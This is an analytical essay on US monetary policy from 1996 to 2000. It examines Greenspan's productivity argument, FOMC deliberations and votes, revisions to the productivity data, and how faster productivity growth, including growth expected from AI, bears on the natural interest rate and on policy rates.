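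The votes understate how divided the Committee was. Janet Yellen, then a Fed governor, and Meyer both voted with Greenspan in July, August and September. Yet Yellen's biographer Owen Ullmann, quoted in The Intercept (2023), describes Committee members "prodding Greenspan to raise interest rates right away". Members who disagreed with the chairman over timing could vote with him and argue for a rise at the next meeting.

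### The meetings of July, August and September

| Meeting | Latest unemployment rate | Policy rate after the meeting | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 July | 5.6% (May) | 5.25% | 11–1 |
| 20 August | 5.4% (July) | 5.25% | 11–1 |
| 24 September | 5.1% (August) | 5.25% | 11–1 |

Gary Stern, president of the Minneapolis Fed, cast the dissenting vote each time. He wanted modestly tighter policy because labour was scarce and he feared that rising inflation would eventually end the expansion.

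According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee Meeting of July 2-3, 1996* (1996), the majority expected the economy to slow without a rate rise because mortgage rates and the dollar had already gone up. They thought that any inflation would build gradually and that a small rate increase later could reverse it. They also judged that policy was not especially loose, since the real policy rate was only slightly below its peak of early 1995, and they expected to learn more from new figures due within weeks. The minutes do not list faster productivity growth among the majority's reasons, although Meyer remembers Greenspan arguing for it at the meeting.

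The Committee did move part of the way towards Stern. Its instructions to the New York Fed, which carries out its decisions in the markets, had been neutral about the direction of the next rate change. In July the members tilted the instructions towards an increase and agreed to consult one another before raising rates. They kept that tilt in August and September.

Committee members thought that productivity gains would offset some of the increase in labour costs but could not tell how much, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee Meeting of August 20, 1996* (1996). Stern dissented because he expected demand to push up inflation "in the absence of a substantial and sustained improvement in productivity". He and Greenspan agreed that productivity mattered but disagreed about whether such an improvement had happened. The majority also worried that investors,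 who did not expect a rate rise, might take one as the first of several and push up long-term rates sharply, hurting an economy that was perhaps already slowing.

Greenspan's argument did not enter the official record until September, when investors were expecting a rate rise. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee Meeting of September 24, 1996* (1996) include a long passage on productivity. Businesses across many industries reported major gains, while the national figures were weak. Members restated Corrado and Slifman's findings in almost the same terms. They noted that measured productivity in unincorporated businesses had been falling for many years, called this implausible and concluded that true productivity growth was probably higher than the statistics showed.

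The members found the implications for inflation unclear, and they still thought it more likely to rise than to fall. Higher productivity had widened profit margins, which could absorb some wage increases for a time. But if costs kept accelerating, firms would eventually raise prices however fast productivity grew. A few members said that the decision was close for them and that they could have voted for a slight rate increase, but they agreed to wait because the outlook was so uncertain.

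Sohn explained the September decision differently, saying "Politics won over economics." The presidential election was six weeks away, and a rate rise would have become a campaign issue. The minutes would be unlikely to record such a motive even if it existed. But the Committee met again on 13 November, a week after the election, and did not raise the rate until the following March. If the election had been the main obstacle, the members who wanted a rise would have got one in November.

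### Why low unemployment did not raise prices

Greenspan relied on two mechanisms, both concerning labour costs. The first is that productivity growth offsets some of the effect of wage growth on costs. A firm's prices depend on its unit labour cost, the wages it pays for each unit of output, which grows at roughly the rate of wage growth minus the rate of productivity growth. If hourly pay rises by 3.5% and productivity by 1%, unit labour cost rises by about 2.5%. If productivity rises by 2% instead, unit labour cost rises by only about 1.5%, and the firm can hold its prices steadier without losing profit.

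This works only if wages don't rise to match, and his second mechanism was a reason they might not. Workers who had watched companies restructure, and who feared that a machine or a cheaper employee would replace them, would settle for smaller raises than low unemployment would normally bring. Committee members accepted a version of this argument. The July and August minutes both attribute modest pay growth to worries about job security, and the August minutes also cite slower growth in the cost of benefits such as health insurance.

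There was little evidence that workers were unusually afraid of losing their jobs. In November Greenspan asked Prell why Americans were saving more than their rising wealth would suggest. Prell listed job insecurity among the possible causes, but added that the staff saw no clear evidence that people were unusually uncertain about their job prospects by historical standards, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Federal Open Market Committee Meeting November 13, 1996* (1996). Fear was also unlikely to restrain wages for ever, and some members had suggested in August that its influence might already be fading.

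Laurence Ball and Robert Moffitt later proposed an explanation that does not depend on fear. In *Productivity Growth and the Phillips Curve* (2001), they argued that workers judge a fair pay rise by what they have been used to. If productivity growth shifts, their aspirations follow only slowly. In simplified form, the relationship is:

change in inflation = a × (natural unemployment − actual unemployment) − b × (productivity growth − wage aspirations)

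The first term is standard. Ball and Moffitt added the second, in which wage aspirations are an average of past real wage growth. The second term is zero when productivity grows at the rate workers expect. When productivity accelerates and aspirations lag, the term is negative, and unemployment can fall for a while without raising inflation.

This example assumes that a and b are equal, only to simplify the arithmetic. If productivity growth rises by 0.9 percentage points and aspirations do not change, the unemployment rate at which inflation is stable falls by 0.9 points. A natural rate of 5.75% would then fall to 4.85%, the level at which a policy rate of 5.25% would have been correct under the rule above.

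Ball and Moffitt found strong support for the extra term in American data, and including it let their equation explain the fall in unemployment after 1995, which standard equations could not. They were writing after the event, however, and already knew the puzzle they had to explain. Their account also implies that Greenspan's good fortune would last only until workers got used to faster growth and asked for pay rises to match. The extra term would then return to zero and the natural rate of unemployment to its old level, even if productivity kept growing quickly. Productivity growth would have to speed up again to keep unemployment below that level.

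### The productivity figures, then and later

Statisticians have since revised the figures for those years, and the St. Louis Fed has compared the two versions.

| Growth in labour productivity over four quarters | To Q3 1995 | To Q3 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| As first reported | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| After revision | 1.6% | 2.5% |

Productivity growth nearly stopped in the early figures but rose by 0.9 percentage points in the revised ones. An economist relying on the early figures would have concluded that capacity was growing more slowly just as unemployment was falling, and would have had a strong reason to raise rates.

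The revisions support Greenspan's distrust of the data, but not quite his explanation of the errors. He thought statisticians were consistently missing productivity gains, but they overstated growth in 1995 and then understated it in 1996, so their worst error was about the direction of change. The September 1996 meeting took place before the third quarter had ended, so the members voted without that quarter's figures and knew only that productivity looked weak.

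Accurate figures might not have settled the argument either. Growth of 2.5% over one year is well within the normal swings that Williams described, and Stockton's warning about temporary rebounds would still have applied. Other forecasters took much longer to change their minds. In early 1996 the President's Council of Economic Advisers projected productivity growth of 1.2% a year until 2002. The Fed's staff did not raise their estimate of the trend to 1.5% until May 1998. Professional forecasters surveyed by the Philadelphia Fed kept theirs at about 1.5% until 2000, when they raised it to about 2.5%.

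Some researchers had better evidence at the time. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt had examined several hundred large firms between 1987 and 1991 and estimated that an extra dollar of computer equipment added about 81 cents of output a year. After depreciation of roughly 30%, the return was about 50%. They wrote the paper in 1993 and presented it at the Fed. Anderson and Kliesen found that academic papers rarely came up in the Committee's transcripts, though they think some members probably heard such results.

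### Insight, luck or caution

Consumer price inflation stayed at about 3% through most of 1996 and rose slightly at the end of the year, when energy prices rose. Core inflation fell gradually through 1996 and 1997. Unemployment kept falling and reached 4.7% in December 1997. In July 1996, most Committee members had expected it to be between 5.5% and 5.75% during 1997.

Some of the improvement in inflation came from changes in how it was measured. The Bureau of Labor Statistics was correcting its methods, partly because economists believed that the consumer price index overstated inflation. Stockton told the Committee in November 1996 that the changes had taken 0.2 percentage points off the index's growth that year and would take off another 0.3 points by 1998. Prell agreed that, without them, the staff's forecast would have shown core inflation edging up. Inflation turned out lower than the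 staff forecast, and the corrections explain a little of the difference.

Greenspan identified information technology in advance as a cause of faster productivity growth, and he was right. Growth increased, the increase lasted, and economists now trace much of it to information technology. His earlier record is less impressive. Economists date the acceleration to around 1995, so he was early or mistaken when he first raised the possibility in 1992, and Stockton's explanation of a normal recovery was better. Greenspan was careful not to ask the Committee to set rates in 1993 on the assumption of a new trend, which would have meant relying on an acceleration that had not begun.

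Greenspan was also lucky that other forces, including cheaper imports and slower growth in benefit costs, were holding inflation down at the same time. It was therefore impossible to tell from low inflation alone which cause was responsible, and his correct guess about productivity would have looked much less wise if import prices had been rising.

Greenspan, Meyer and the members who found the September decision close were all reluctant to act on a forecast of inflation when inflation itself was not rising. Meyer voted to hold although he did not believe in the New Economy, and the members who found the decision close voted to hold while thinking that a rise might be right. Greenspan had not yet convinced the FOMC that the economy was changing. Anderson and Kliesen write that he did so "nearly single-handedly", which may be fair for the whole decade, but they also note that in 1996 he had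 persuaded few of his colleagues about the productivity figures.

That reluctance was reasonable because inflation forecasts had been poor. In November, Robert Parry, president of the San Francisco Fed, reported that standard equations linking inflation to unemployment had been overpredicting inflation for some time, and that the error had grown large in the third quarter. He lowered his forecast for 1997 to just under 3%, but still thought the risks were toward higher inflation because the old relationship might return. A central banker could see from these errors that something had changed, and could wait without knowing whether computers were the cause. The St. Louis Fed gave its review of the year's decisions, *The FOMC in 1996*, the subtitle "watchful waiting."

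Caution seems to best explain the Committee's decision, while Greenspan's theory about productivity explains why he in particular was so willing to wait. His standing also mattered. Many members were leaning toward an increase, and a chairman who shared the staff's view could probably have won a majority for one. The St. Louis Fed concludes that Greenspan's hunches "likely prevented increases" in the policy rate in 1996, which seems right if the claim is taken no further.

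The decision was also less risky than it later seemed. Sohn and others were calling for an increase of a quarter of a point, and the Committee expected to be able to make it a few months later without much harm. Robert Brusca, an economist at Nikko Securities in New York, pointed out the danger of waiting. In 1994 the Fed had paused its increases from August to November and then had to raise the rate by three quarters of a point at once. Waiting in 1996 risked another sharp increase like that, but not a return to the inflation of the 1970s, because the real policy rate was above 2% and every member said that inflation must not rise.

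Greenspan did not ask for a cut, though his hypothesis could have supported one if the natural rate of unemployment had fallen far enough. His colleagues could vote for a hold if they merely doubted the staff's inflation forecast, but a cut would have required them to believe in productivity gains that they could not see in the data. The previous winter, the Committee had cut the policy rate to keep falling inflation from pushing up the real rate, but when inflation fell again in 1997, it let the real rate climb to around 3%, about as high as at the peak of the 1994–95 tightening. In March 1997, with core inflation still drifting down, the Committee raised the policy rate to 5.5%.

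## From holding to raising rates, 1997 to 2000

The FOMC raised interest rates only once between early 1995 and the middle of 1999, from 5.25% to 5.5% in March 1997. According to the St. Louis Fed, the Committee cited "persisting strength in demand", which it feared would lead to inflation later. Wolman (2026), in *Al Broaddus, Productivity Growth and Monetary Policy in the 1990s*, quotes the minutes of the meeting, in which members saw a clear need for "preemptive policy action" and little risk to the expansion. The increase did not mean that Greenspan had changed his mind about productivity. In February he had told the Committee that the one thing it knew about the official productivity figures was that they were wrong.

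The Committee then left the policy rate at 5.5% for about a year and a half. As core consumer price inflation fell from around 3% towards 2%, the real rate rose to about 3% in 1997. Musalem says this approach became known as opportunistic disinflation. When cheap imports and other lucky events reduced inflation, the Fed preserved the decline by not cutting rates, but it did not engineer a slowdown to reduce inflation.

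Whether a real rate of 3% was tight depends on r*. The St. Louis Fed describes policy in these years as relatively tight, and it was tighter than in most of the decade. But Anderson and Kliesen reproduce a 2004 Fed staff chart in which the estimated range for r* rises above its historical average in 1994 and stays there until the 2001 recession. If r* had also risen to 3%, policy was not restraining the economy.

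In May 1997 Al Broaddus, president of the Richmond Fed, told the Committee that households and firms expecting higher incomes would borrow to spend some of that money before the economy had produced the extra output. He argued that real rates would therefore have to rise even if Greenspan was right about productivity. In July he pointed to investment as evidence. Over the previous year, spending on equipment had grown by 10.5% and spending on commercial buildings by 9.6%. Spending on buildings had grown by only 2.7% a year over the four years before that. He voted for tighter policy in November and December, but was outvoted. By May 1998 he acknowledged that the inflation he had predicted had not arrived, though he kept to his argument about real rates.

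The staff's forecasts were going wrong in the same way, and in March 1998 Prell conceded that Greenspan had been right to call their growth forecast too low. The Committee still tilted its instructions towards a rate increase, because it did not think it could count on further productivity gains to offset rising pay. That spring, the next move in the policy rate looked likely to be up.

### The cuts of 1998

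That changed after a debt crisis spread through Asia, Russia defaulted, and Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a large American hedge fund, nearly collapsed. By November the Committee had lowered the policy rate by three quarters of a point, to 4.75%. Musalem stresses that it did so to protect financial stability, not to make room for higher productivity. Broaddus later recalled that many members had seen the last cut as extra insurance in case the turmoil spread to the wider economy.

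The turmoil passed within months, but the Committee left the cuts in place. At its first meeting of 1999, Greenspan argued against reversing them yet because he found no inflation in the latest price indexes or in the costs that feed into them. Hourly pay at nonfinancial corporations had risen 4% during 1998 and productivity 3.8%, so unit labour costs had barely changed.

His explanation for low inflation had changed since 1996, but he still advised waiting, which a sceptic could fairly have complained about. He said workers' fear of losing their jobs had "if anything" eased, so it could not explain why pay growth was flat or slowing while the labour market tightened. He now thought companies had lost the power to raise prices. Falling trade barriers let spare capacity in one part of the world hold down prices in another, and the prices of high-tech goods were dropping 17% or 18% a year,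 compared with about 4% in the early 1990s.

Greenspan's colleagues were growing uneasy. William Poole, president of the St. Louis Fed, expected the Committee would need to start raising the rate that spring. In May, Meyer asked whether members were now optimistic enough about productivity to keep the full 1998 rate reduction, even though the gloomy forecast behind it had been abandoned. He thought the staff's new estimate of the productivity trend was too high.

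### From extra supply to excess demand

The evidence for faster productivity growth had become much stronger by then. According to Wolman, output per hour at nonfinancial corporations grew by 3.1% a year from 1996 to 1999, compared with 1.9% from 1971 to 1995. Earlier spurts of that size had come just after recessions, but this one came late in an expansion, when productivity growth often fades. That made Stockton's old objection about temporary rebounds much weaker. The staff repeatedly raised their estimate of the trend.

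| Meeting | Staff estimate of trend productivity growth | Policy rate after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| May 1998 | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| March 1999 | 1.9% | 4.75% |
| May 1999 | 2.25% | 4.75% |
| February 2000 | 3.0% | 5.75% |
| March 2000 | 3.2% | 6.0% |
| August 2000 | 3.5% | 6.5% |

From mid-1999, the Committee raised the policy rate as the estimate of productivity growth rose, because it had come to believe that productivity gains were adding to demand faster than to supply.

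Anderson and Kliesen trace the idea through the transcripts. In June 1998 Greenspan described a "virtuous circle" in which faster productivity growth led analysts to expect higher profits, share prices rose, and households spent some of their new wealth. This was good news because productivity growth was also holding prices down. But the same process could cause problems if spending grew faster than output, and Broaddus had already spent a year making a similar point about borrowing.

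In October 1999 Greenspan still resisted the staff's forecast of higher inflation. He said the staff assumed in their models that productivity would keep growing at a constant rate, although its growth rate had risen by about half a percentage point a year since early 1997. As a result, they had repeatedly predicted too little growth and too much inflation. He feared that the Committee might mistake a harmless expansion for overheating. But he conceded that demand was growing faster than potential supply even on his own assumptions. Accelerating productivity could delay inflation, perhaps for a long time, but the number of people looking for work was shrinking, and at some point pay would rise faster than productivity.

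By November he was putting more weight on the danger. He explained that if households spent only what they earned from producing the extra output, demand and supply would grow together and put no new pressure on prices. But households whose shares had risen were also spending part of their capital gains, which added demand with no matching output. Imports or newly hired workers had to meet that extra demand.

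Greenspan quantified this in testimony to Congress on 17 February 2000 (Federal Reserve, 2000). Historically, he said, people had eventually spent three to four cents of every extra dollar of stock market wealth. He estimated that spending out of capital gains had added about one percentage point a year to the growth of American purchases over the previous five years. Imports had met roughly half of the additional demand created by these gains and other influences, and additional workers, including immigrants, had met the rest, but neither source could expand without limit.

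His remedy was higher real long-term interest rates. These would reduce the value that investors put on future profits, and he wanted them high enough that household wealth grew no faster than household income. He did not think share prices had to fall. Investors had already pushed up the real yield on medium-quality corporate bonds by more than a percentage point in two years, but expected profits had risen enough to outweigh this.

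The one-point estimate relied on a wealth effect that economists disputed. Greenspan mentioned that the staffs of the New York Fed and the Board disagreed about it. Anderson and Kliesen find no evidence for an effect that strong in the materials presented to the Committee, and they complain that members based their changing views on consumer and business sentiment without any model of it. The Committee was also reluctant to explain its thinking about productivity in public. In June 1999 Greenspan opposed raising its official ranges for money growth, partly because doing so would have revealed that the staff had more than doubled their estimate of the productivity trend. He compared himself to a politician trying to avoid certain questions.

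### Six increases in eleven months

The Committee raised the policy rate to 5% on 30 June 1999, with one dissent, and made two more quarter-point increases in August and November. The three increases only reversed the cuts of 1998. In August, Greenspan told members that he saw no inflation in the basic price data but still recommended an increase. Anderson and Kliesen interpret this as a concession to colleagues who wanted to raise rates. In December the Committee held the rate at 5.5% to avoid disturbing financial markets while banks and companies prepared for possible computer failures at the start of 2000.

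The increase to 5.75% on 2 February 2000 was therefore the first to take the rate above its level before the Russian default. In announcing it, the Federal Reserve (2000) warned that demand would keep outgrowing potential supply "even after taking account of the pronounced rise in productivity growth". According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2000), members agreed that faster productivity growth had raised potential output, but thought it had raised demand by more, because firms wanted more equipment and shareholders felt richer. They thought high real rates were needed to restore the balance, and were not sure that market rates would rise far enough unless the Fed raised its own rate too. Some also noted that oil and import prices, which had been holding inflation down, had begun to rise.

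A few members wanted to raise rates by half a point in February. Most preferred a smaller increase because inflation was still low and they were unsure how the economy was responding to earlier increases. Greenspan worried that moving too aggressively could "crack" the stock market. The members forecast inflation of 1.75% to 2% for 2000, no higher than in 1999, although they presumably assumed further rate rises.

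The staff's model supported the Committee's reasoning. Williams describes a simulation prepared for the February meeting in which faster productivity growth raised demand more than supply in the near term, so real interest rates had to rise sooner than they otherwise would have. Donald Kohn, the Fed's director of monetary affairs, had earlier reported a similar exercise in which productivity growth rose by one percentage point in 1999 and stayed higher for ten years. Firms invested heavily to keep their capital growing in line with output, and households spent more because they expected permanently higher incomes, while supply grew only gradually. Inflation was lower for a time, but Kohn warned that it would pick up again if unemployment stayed low, even though the productivity gains were permanent. Ball and Moffitt's account of slowly adjusting wage demands has the same implication.

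A simulation like this can show that the Committee's argument was coherent, but not how large excess demand was in 2000. That depended on how much of the boom households and investors had already anticipated. In August 2000, three months after the last rate increase, Stockton told the Committee that investors had probably seen the productivity gains coming before economists did. The staff therefore didn't expect productivity-driven share prices to boost spending any further. If he was right, most of the extra demand in the simulations had arrived before the Committee finished raising rates.

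The Committee raised the rate again in March, to 6%, according to CNNfn's *A 1/2-point Feb. rate hike?* (2000). Meyer said the move was preemptive, since core inflation was still well contained. The final increase, on 16 May, was twice as large and took the rate to 6.5%. *Current Economic and Financial Conditions* (2000), a confidential Federal Reserve staff briefing for that meeting, estimated that the economy had grown at an annual rate of about 5% in the first quarter, with a surge in private spending.

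In arguing for the half-point increase, Greenspan again questioned the published productivity figures. After an adjustment for defence spending, they implied growth of only 1.5% in the first quarter, and he told the Committee that he did not believe it "for a fraction of a second". Data on company incomes and profits implied 6%. He had used the same argument in 1996 to justify waiting, but now he said it was why he was not worried about raising the rate quickly.

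In June a Fed governor, Edward Gramlich, suggested that the Committee might have raised rates enough. He put long-run core inflation at about 2% and used the bond market to estimate a long-run real rate of about 4%, which implied a neutral policy rate of 6%. Adding half a point for caution about inflation gave 6.5%, where the Fed's rate already was. He did not expect a recession, but growth had slowed sharply, and he warned his colleagues about raising rates too far.

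Gramlich's calculation is close to the simple policy rule. With inflation at 2%, unemployment at 4% and natural unemployment at 5% (which Gramlich feared might be too low), the rule gives a policy rate of 7% if r* is 4%, but only 5% if r* is 2%, the value used in the example for 1996. Whether the Fed's 6.5% was moderate or severe therefore depended on how far the boom had raised r*.

### Jobs, share prices and the recession of 2001

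Employment is the strongest point in favour of the Fed's record. Unemployment was about 4% in 2000, two percentage points below the 6% that the Congressional Budget Office had expected. By Powell's 2018 measure, that difference equals 3.2 million jobs, or a little under 3 million after allowing for the smaller labour force of 2000. The gain is about 2 million jobs when measured against the 5.5% that Rivlin had considered sustainable. Greenspan told Congress that many of the new jobs had gone to people who had struggled to find a first job.

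These figures are upper limits for what patience achieved. They are based on the assumption that a less patient Fed would have kept raising rates until unemployment stopped falling at 5.5% or 6%, but the increase under discussion in 1996 was a quarter of a point. Firms hired because demand was strong and productivity gains kept labour affordable. The Fed contributed by not stopping them, which still mattered a great deal if the alternative was a committee that treated 6% unemployment as a floor.

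A second judgement is that the Fed fuelled a bubble in share prices. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose by 441% between the end of 1994 and the end of 1999. The best evidence is the 1998 rate cuts, which made credit cheaper in a booming economy and were not fully reversed until November 1999. Greenspan referred that October to "a bubble that can't persist", so he was aware of the danger.

The timing of the cuts fits the boom in shares less well over the whole period. Analysts had begun raising their forecasts of company profits in early 1995, and share prices climbed through 1997 and early 1998, when the real policy rate was about 3%. They also kept climbing after the Fed began raising rates. In February 2000, members remarked that shares had withstood higher interest rates well, and attributed this to rising profit expectations. A slightly higher policy rate in 1999 would probably have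 had little effect on investors who expected profits to grow by 13% or 14% a year, as analysts were predicting in 1998. The cuts may have prolonged the boom, but they seem unlikely to have been its main cause.

Critics also blame the final increases for the recession of 2001. *The FED's Year 2000 Transcripts*, a 2006 post on the economics blog Angry Bear, bases this argument on timing. The Nasdaq had already fallen by nearly 30% when the Committee met in May 2000, and that quarter was the last of solid growth before the downturn. The Fed then left the rate at 6.5% until January 2001, when weak figures for employment, profits and retail sales led the Committee to confer by telephone. Anderson and Kliesen, also critical, describe the Committee as fighting "an inflation not yet in evidence" and think that its reliance on forecasts from flawed models sometimes misled it.

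A slowdown usually follows rate rises made late in a boom, whether or not they caused it, so the order of events is weak evidence. Inflation also did increase. Consumer prices had been rising by 1% to 2% a year until early 1999 but rose by 3% to 4% from early 2000, and forecasters who had long overestimated inflation began to underestimate it. Energy accounted for some of the increase, and core inflation was much steadier, which is why Musalem can write of an overheating economy with rising inflation while Anderson and Kliesen see hardly any. The choice of index also changes how tight policy looks. Using consumer price inflation of 3% to 4%, the real policy rate was between 2.5% and 3.5%, about the same as in 1997, when the economy was thriving, but using Gramlich's inflation figure of 2%, it was 4.5%.

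The end of the stock market boom also contributed to the downturn. If capital gains had been adding a percentage point a year to spending growth, as Greenspan estimated, growth would have slowed by about that much once share prices stopped rising faster than incomes, even without a rate rise. Falling share prices would have slowed it further, and they made it harder for young technology companies to raise money for equipment. In August 2000 Stockton saw few signs that higher long-term rates had hurt business investment, and he did not expect the boom to end soon. The rate increases may have helped bring share prices down, so their effect cannot be cleanly separated from that of the crash. The increases probably made the downturn somewhat worse, but there is little reason to think that a policy rate of 6% would have prevented it.

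The same technology boom had by then led the Fed first to hold rates and later to raise them. Belief in the boom does not explain the difference, since members voted to hold in 1996, when most doubted that productivity had accelerated, and to raise rates in 2000, when nearly all accepted that it had. Meyer, who had come to accept Greenspan's theory, used it to argue for higher rates. Other economic conditions had changed since 1996. Unemployment had fallen from just over 5% to about 4%, import and oil prices were no longer holding down inflation, and households were spending stock gains they had made since then.

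## When faster productivity growth lowers or raises the right interest rate

Greenspan argued in 1996 that faster productivity growth justified patience, and Broaddus argued in 1997 that it justified higher rates. Both reasoned correctly from their own assumptions, which differed mainly over whether households and firms expected the gains to continue. In economic theory, that expectation determines whether faster productivity growth lowers or raises the right interest rate.

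### Expected growth and r*

Economists usually start from a relation between r* and the growth that people expect:

r* = impatience + (preference parameter × expected growth)

Growth here means growth in consumption per person, which follows productivity over long periods. Impatience is the return people want for putting off spending even when they expect no growth. The preference parameter measures how much they dislike an uneven standard of living. The more they dislike it, the more they want to borrow against higher future incomes, and the more r* rises when expected growth rises. Broaddus made this argument to the FOMC, and Wolman traces it to a 1930 book by the economist Irving Fisher.

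Holston, Laubach and Williams (2016), in *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest*, set the parameter to 1, so that r* moves one for one with trend growth. An earlier estimate was close to 1, and the data did not allow a much more precise one. They added a second term for everything else that moves r*, such as government borrowing or the world's supply of savings.

If impatience is 0.5% and people expect growth of 1.5% a year, r* is 2%, as in the earlier examples. If productivity then jumps by 2% but the gain fades by a tenth each year, productivity next year will be only 1.8% above its old path, so expected growth and r* both fall by 0.2 points. If trend growth instead rises permanently from 1.5% to 2.5%, r* rises by one point.

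| Change in productivity | Expected growth next year | r* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| One-time gain of 2% that fades by a tenth a year | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| One-time gain of 2% that lasts | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Trend growth rises by one point | 2.5% | 3.0% |

In the third row, people are permanently richer but have no reason to expect further gains, so r* doesn't move. Many explanations of the recent productivity figures belong in that row. Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee discussed four explanations in *Remarks on Productivity Growth and Monetary Policy* (2025). Working from home, workers moving to jobs that suit them better, and a jump in the number of new firms would each raise productivity once. Only the fourth, a new technology spreading from one industry to the next, could raise its growth rate for years. His staff ranked 63 industries by how much their productivity growth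 had picked up since before the pandemic, and seven or eight of the top ten looked technology-intensive. Goolsbee took this as a reason to think the gains might continue, but not as proof.

It is hard to argue for lower rates on the grounds that AI will transform the economy for decades, because r* rises most in that case. A modest productivity gain that soon fades supports only a small cut.

A rise in r* is also hard to verify. The US estimates by Holston and colleagues have an average standard error of 1.1 percentage points, even with decades of later data. A one-point rise, like the one in the last row, would be smaller than that, so a central bank could not confirm it from the estimates alone.

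### Three situations, and an objection to each

r* is only one part of the policy rate. Productivity gains also lower firms' costs, and the simple rule cuts the policy rate by 0.75 points when inflation falls by half a point. In his May 2026 speech, Musalem went through three situations in which officials might invoke productivity to justify lower rates.

In the first case, the gains have already arrived. Costs fall, which reduces inflation, but people who expect higher incomes spend more and firms compete for workers, which increases it. If the gains are short-lived, the fall in costs tends to have the larger effect, and the central bank can cut rates. If they last, demand can grow enough to outweigh it. The objection to cutting is that central banks usually don't know how long the gains will last. Musalem's staff put the chance that the United States was in a high-growth period at one in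 four.

The second situation is a news shock, in which people learn of future productivity gains and spend more before the gains arrive. Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan simulated one in the St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026). In their model, households and firms become convinced that productivity will be substantially higher in a year. Households start spending the income they expect and firms start investing, although the economy's productive capacity hasn't grown yet. Output and inflation rise, and the central bank raises its rate.

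After a year, the outcome depends on whether the news was true. If the gains arrive, potential output increases, inflation falls back towards 2% and the central bank can lower the rate again. If they don't, spending and investment fall abruptly. Inflation still stays high because capacity never grew to match the demand that had built up, so the central bank keeps its rate above normal in a stagnant economy.

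The two economists also modeled a central bank that keeps its rate unchanged throughout because it expects future supply growth to contain inflation. The first jump in inflation is much larger. Inflation then stays above target even though the productivity gains arrive. Higher productivity makes investment more profitable and raises r*, so an unchanged policy rate becomes steadily looser.

Musalem concludes that a central bank should raise rates now to restrain the extra demand, then cut them later if the supply appears. The objection is that if the supply does appear, the higher rates will have reduced output in the meantime. He evidently thinks this would do less harm than leaving rates alone and finding that the supply doesn't appear. The simulation supports him, at least for a news shock as strong and as widely believed as the one in the model. It provides little evidence about a weaker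 shock, which might need no response at all.

The third claim is that low rates encourage research and investment, which raises productivity and so eventually reduces inflation. This mechanism is plausible, and the St. Louis Fed economists acknowledge that their model leaves it out, since productivity in the model doesn't respond to interest rates. It may matter more now that AI firms borrow for their data centres than it did when they paid for them out of earnings.

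Musalem replies that the policy could defeat itself, because a loss of confidence in the Fed would raise the long-term rates that firms pay to invest. Even if the policy worked, the lasting growth it produced would raise r* like any other growth, so the central bank would later have to raise rates.

### Telling a new trend from a good year

All three situations depend on what people believe about future productivity, and they form those beliefs from noisy figures. The recognition problem that Williams described applies to households and firms as much as to the Fed. He models it with a Kalman filter, a standard statistical tool for separating a slow-moving trend from short-lived noise. For annual productivity figures it comes down to one line:

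new trend estimate = old estimate + gain × (latest growth − old estimate)

The gain is the share of each year's surprise that goes into the estimate of the trend. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004) set it at 0.115 in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, the source of the filter. If the estimate is 1.5% and productivity grows by 2.5%, the new estimate is 1.615%. The gain is low because the trend normally moves little compared with the noise. A value of 0.115 implies that the typical yearly change in the trend is about an eighth the size of the typical yearly noise.

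The estimate therefore adjusts slowly. If trend growth rises from 1.5% to 2.5% and productivity then grows by exactly 2.5% every year, the estimate reaches only about 1.8% after three years and takes almost six years to get halfway, to 2.0%. Noise and revisions in real data would make the path less smooth.

Edge and colleagues fed the filter the figures economists had at the start of each year, then repeated this with the figures as revised by 2004. They compared both sets of results with the long-run forecasts in the Philadelphia Fed's survey.

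| Estimate of trend productivity growth | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, real-time data | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Professional forecasters | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Filter, revised data | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 2.0% |

The forecasters' estimates were consistently a little higher than the filter's, perhaps because the survey doesn't specify which measure of productivity it means, but the two moved closely together. Both dipped in 1997, recovered slowly and jumped in 2000. In late 1999 statisticians changed how they measured output, which raised past growth as well and accounted for part of the jump. With revised data, the filter's estimates show neither the dip nor the jump, so the forecasters seem to have been reacting sensibly to bad figures. The filter also tracked White House economists' estimates reasonably well as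 they slowly fell in the 1970s. Williams adds that it has kept tracking the survey in the two decades since he and his co-authors built it, which is better evidence than a good fit to the years they had studied.

The choice of gain is less certain than the fit suggests. One estimate of the gain had a margin of error that included zero, and a gain of zero would mean that the trend never changes. Edge and colleagues also tried a gain of 0.22, but the resulting estimates fluctuated more than any published forecast did.

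### Fast and slow recognition

Williams used the New York Fed's model of the US economy to simulate a lasting rise in productivity growth, first assuming that everyone recognises it immediately. Real interest rates and consumption jump, as the relation between growth and r* implies. But people work less, because they already feel rich and want more leisure as well as more goods. Investment also falls sharply, because higher real rates make firms want less capital per unit of output than they have, so they stop adding capital until output catches up. Economists have known about this result since the 1990s and call it "perverse", because actual productivity booms bring plenty of work and investment.

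When people recognize the faster growth only as quickly as the filter does, the simulation looks much more like the late 1990s. At first they take most of the improvement for a one-time gain, so they don't feel much richer and real rates barely move, while firms can already produce more with each worker and machine. Consumption and investment both grow faster, and hours worked dip only slightly. Real rates rise over several years as people come to recognize the faster growth, and the economy ends up where it would have if they had recognized it immediately. If the gains come through new equipment, as they did with computers, the investment boom is larger and real rates rise earlier.

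Inflation falls in both versions, but by less than 0.1 percentage points if recognition is immediate. The fall is larger and lasts longer if recognition is slow, because wages and prices take time to adjust. As in Ball and Moffitt's account, pay rises keep reflecting the old trend, so unit labour costs stay below what firms planned until pay catches up. Spending stays modest in the meantime because people don't yet expect the extra income. If everyone recognises the change at once, wages and spending rise immediately, so there is little downward pressure on prices.

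Williams concludes that a lasting shift in productivity growth will at first look like a temporary one. This justifies Greenspan's patience in 1996 better than the idea that productivity gains always lower inflation. Because forecasters still expected slow growth, r* would have risen little, and firms would have had unexpected cost savings. It also explains why such patience is justified only for a while, since the savings shrink and r* rises as people learn that the shift is lasting.

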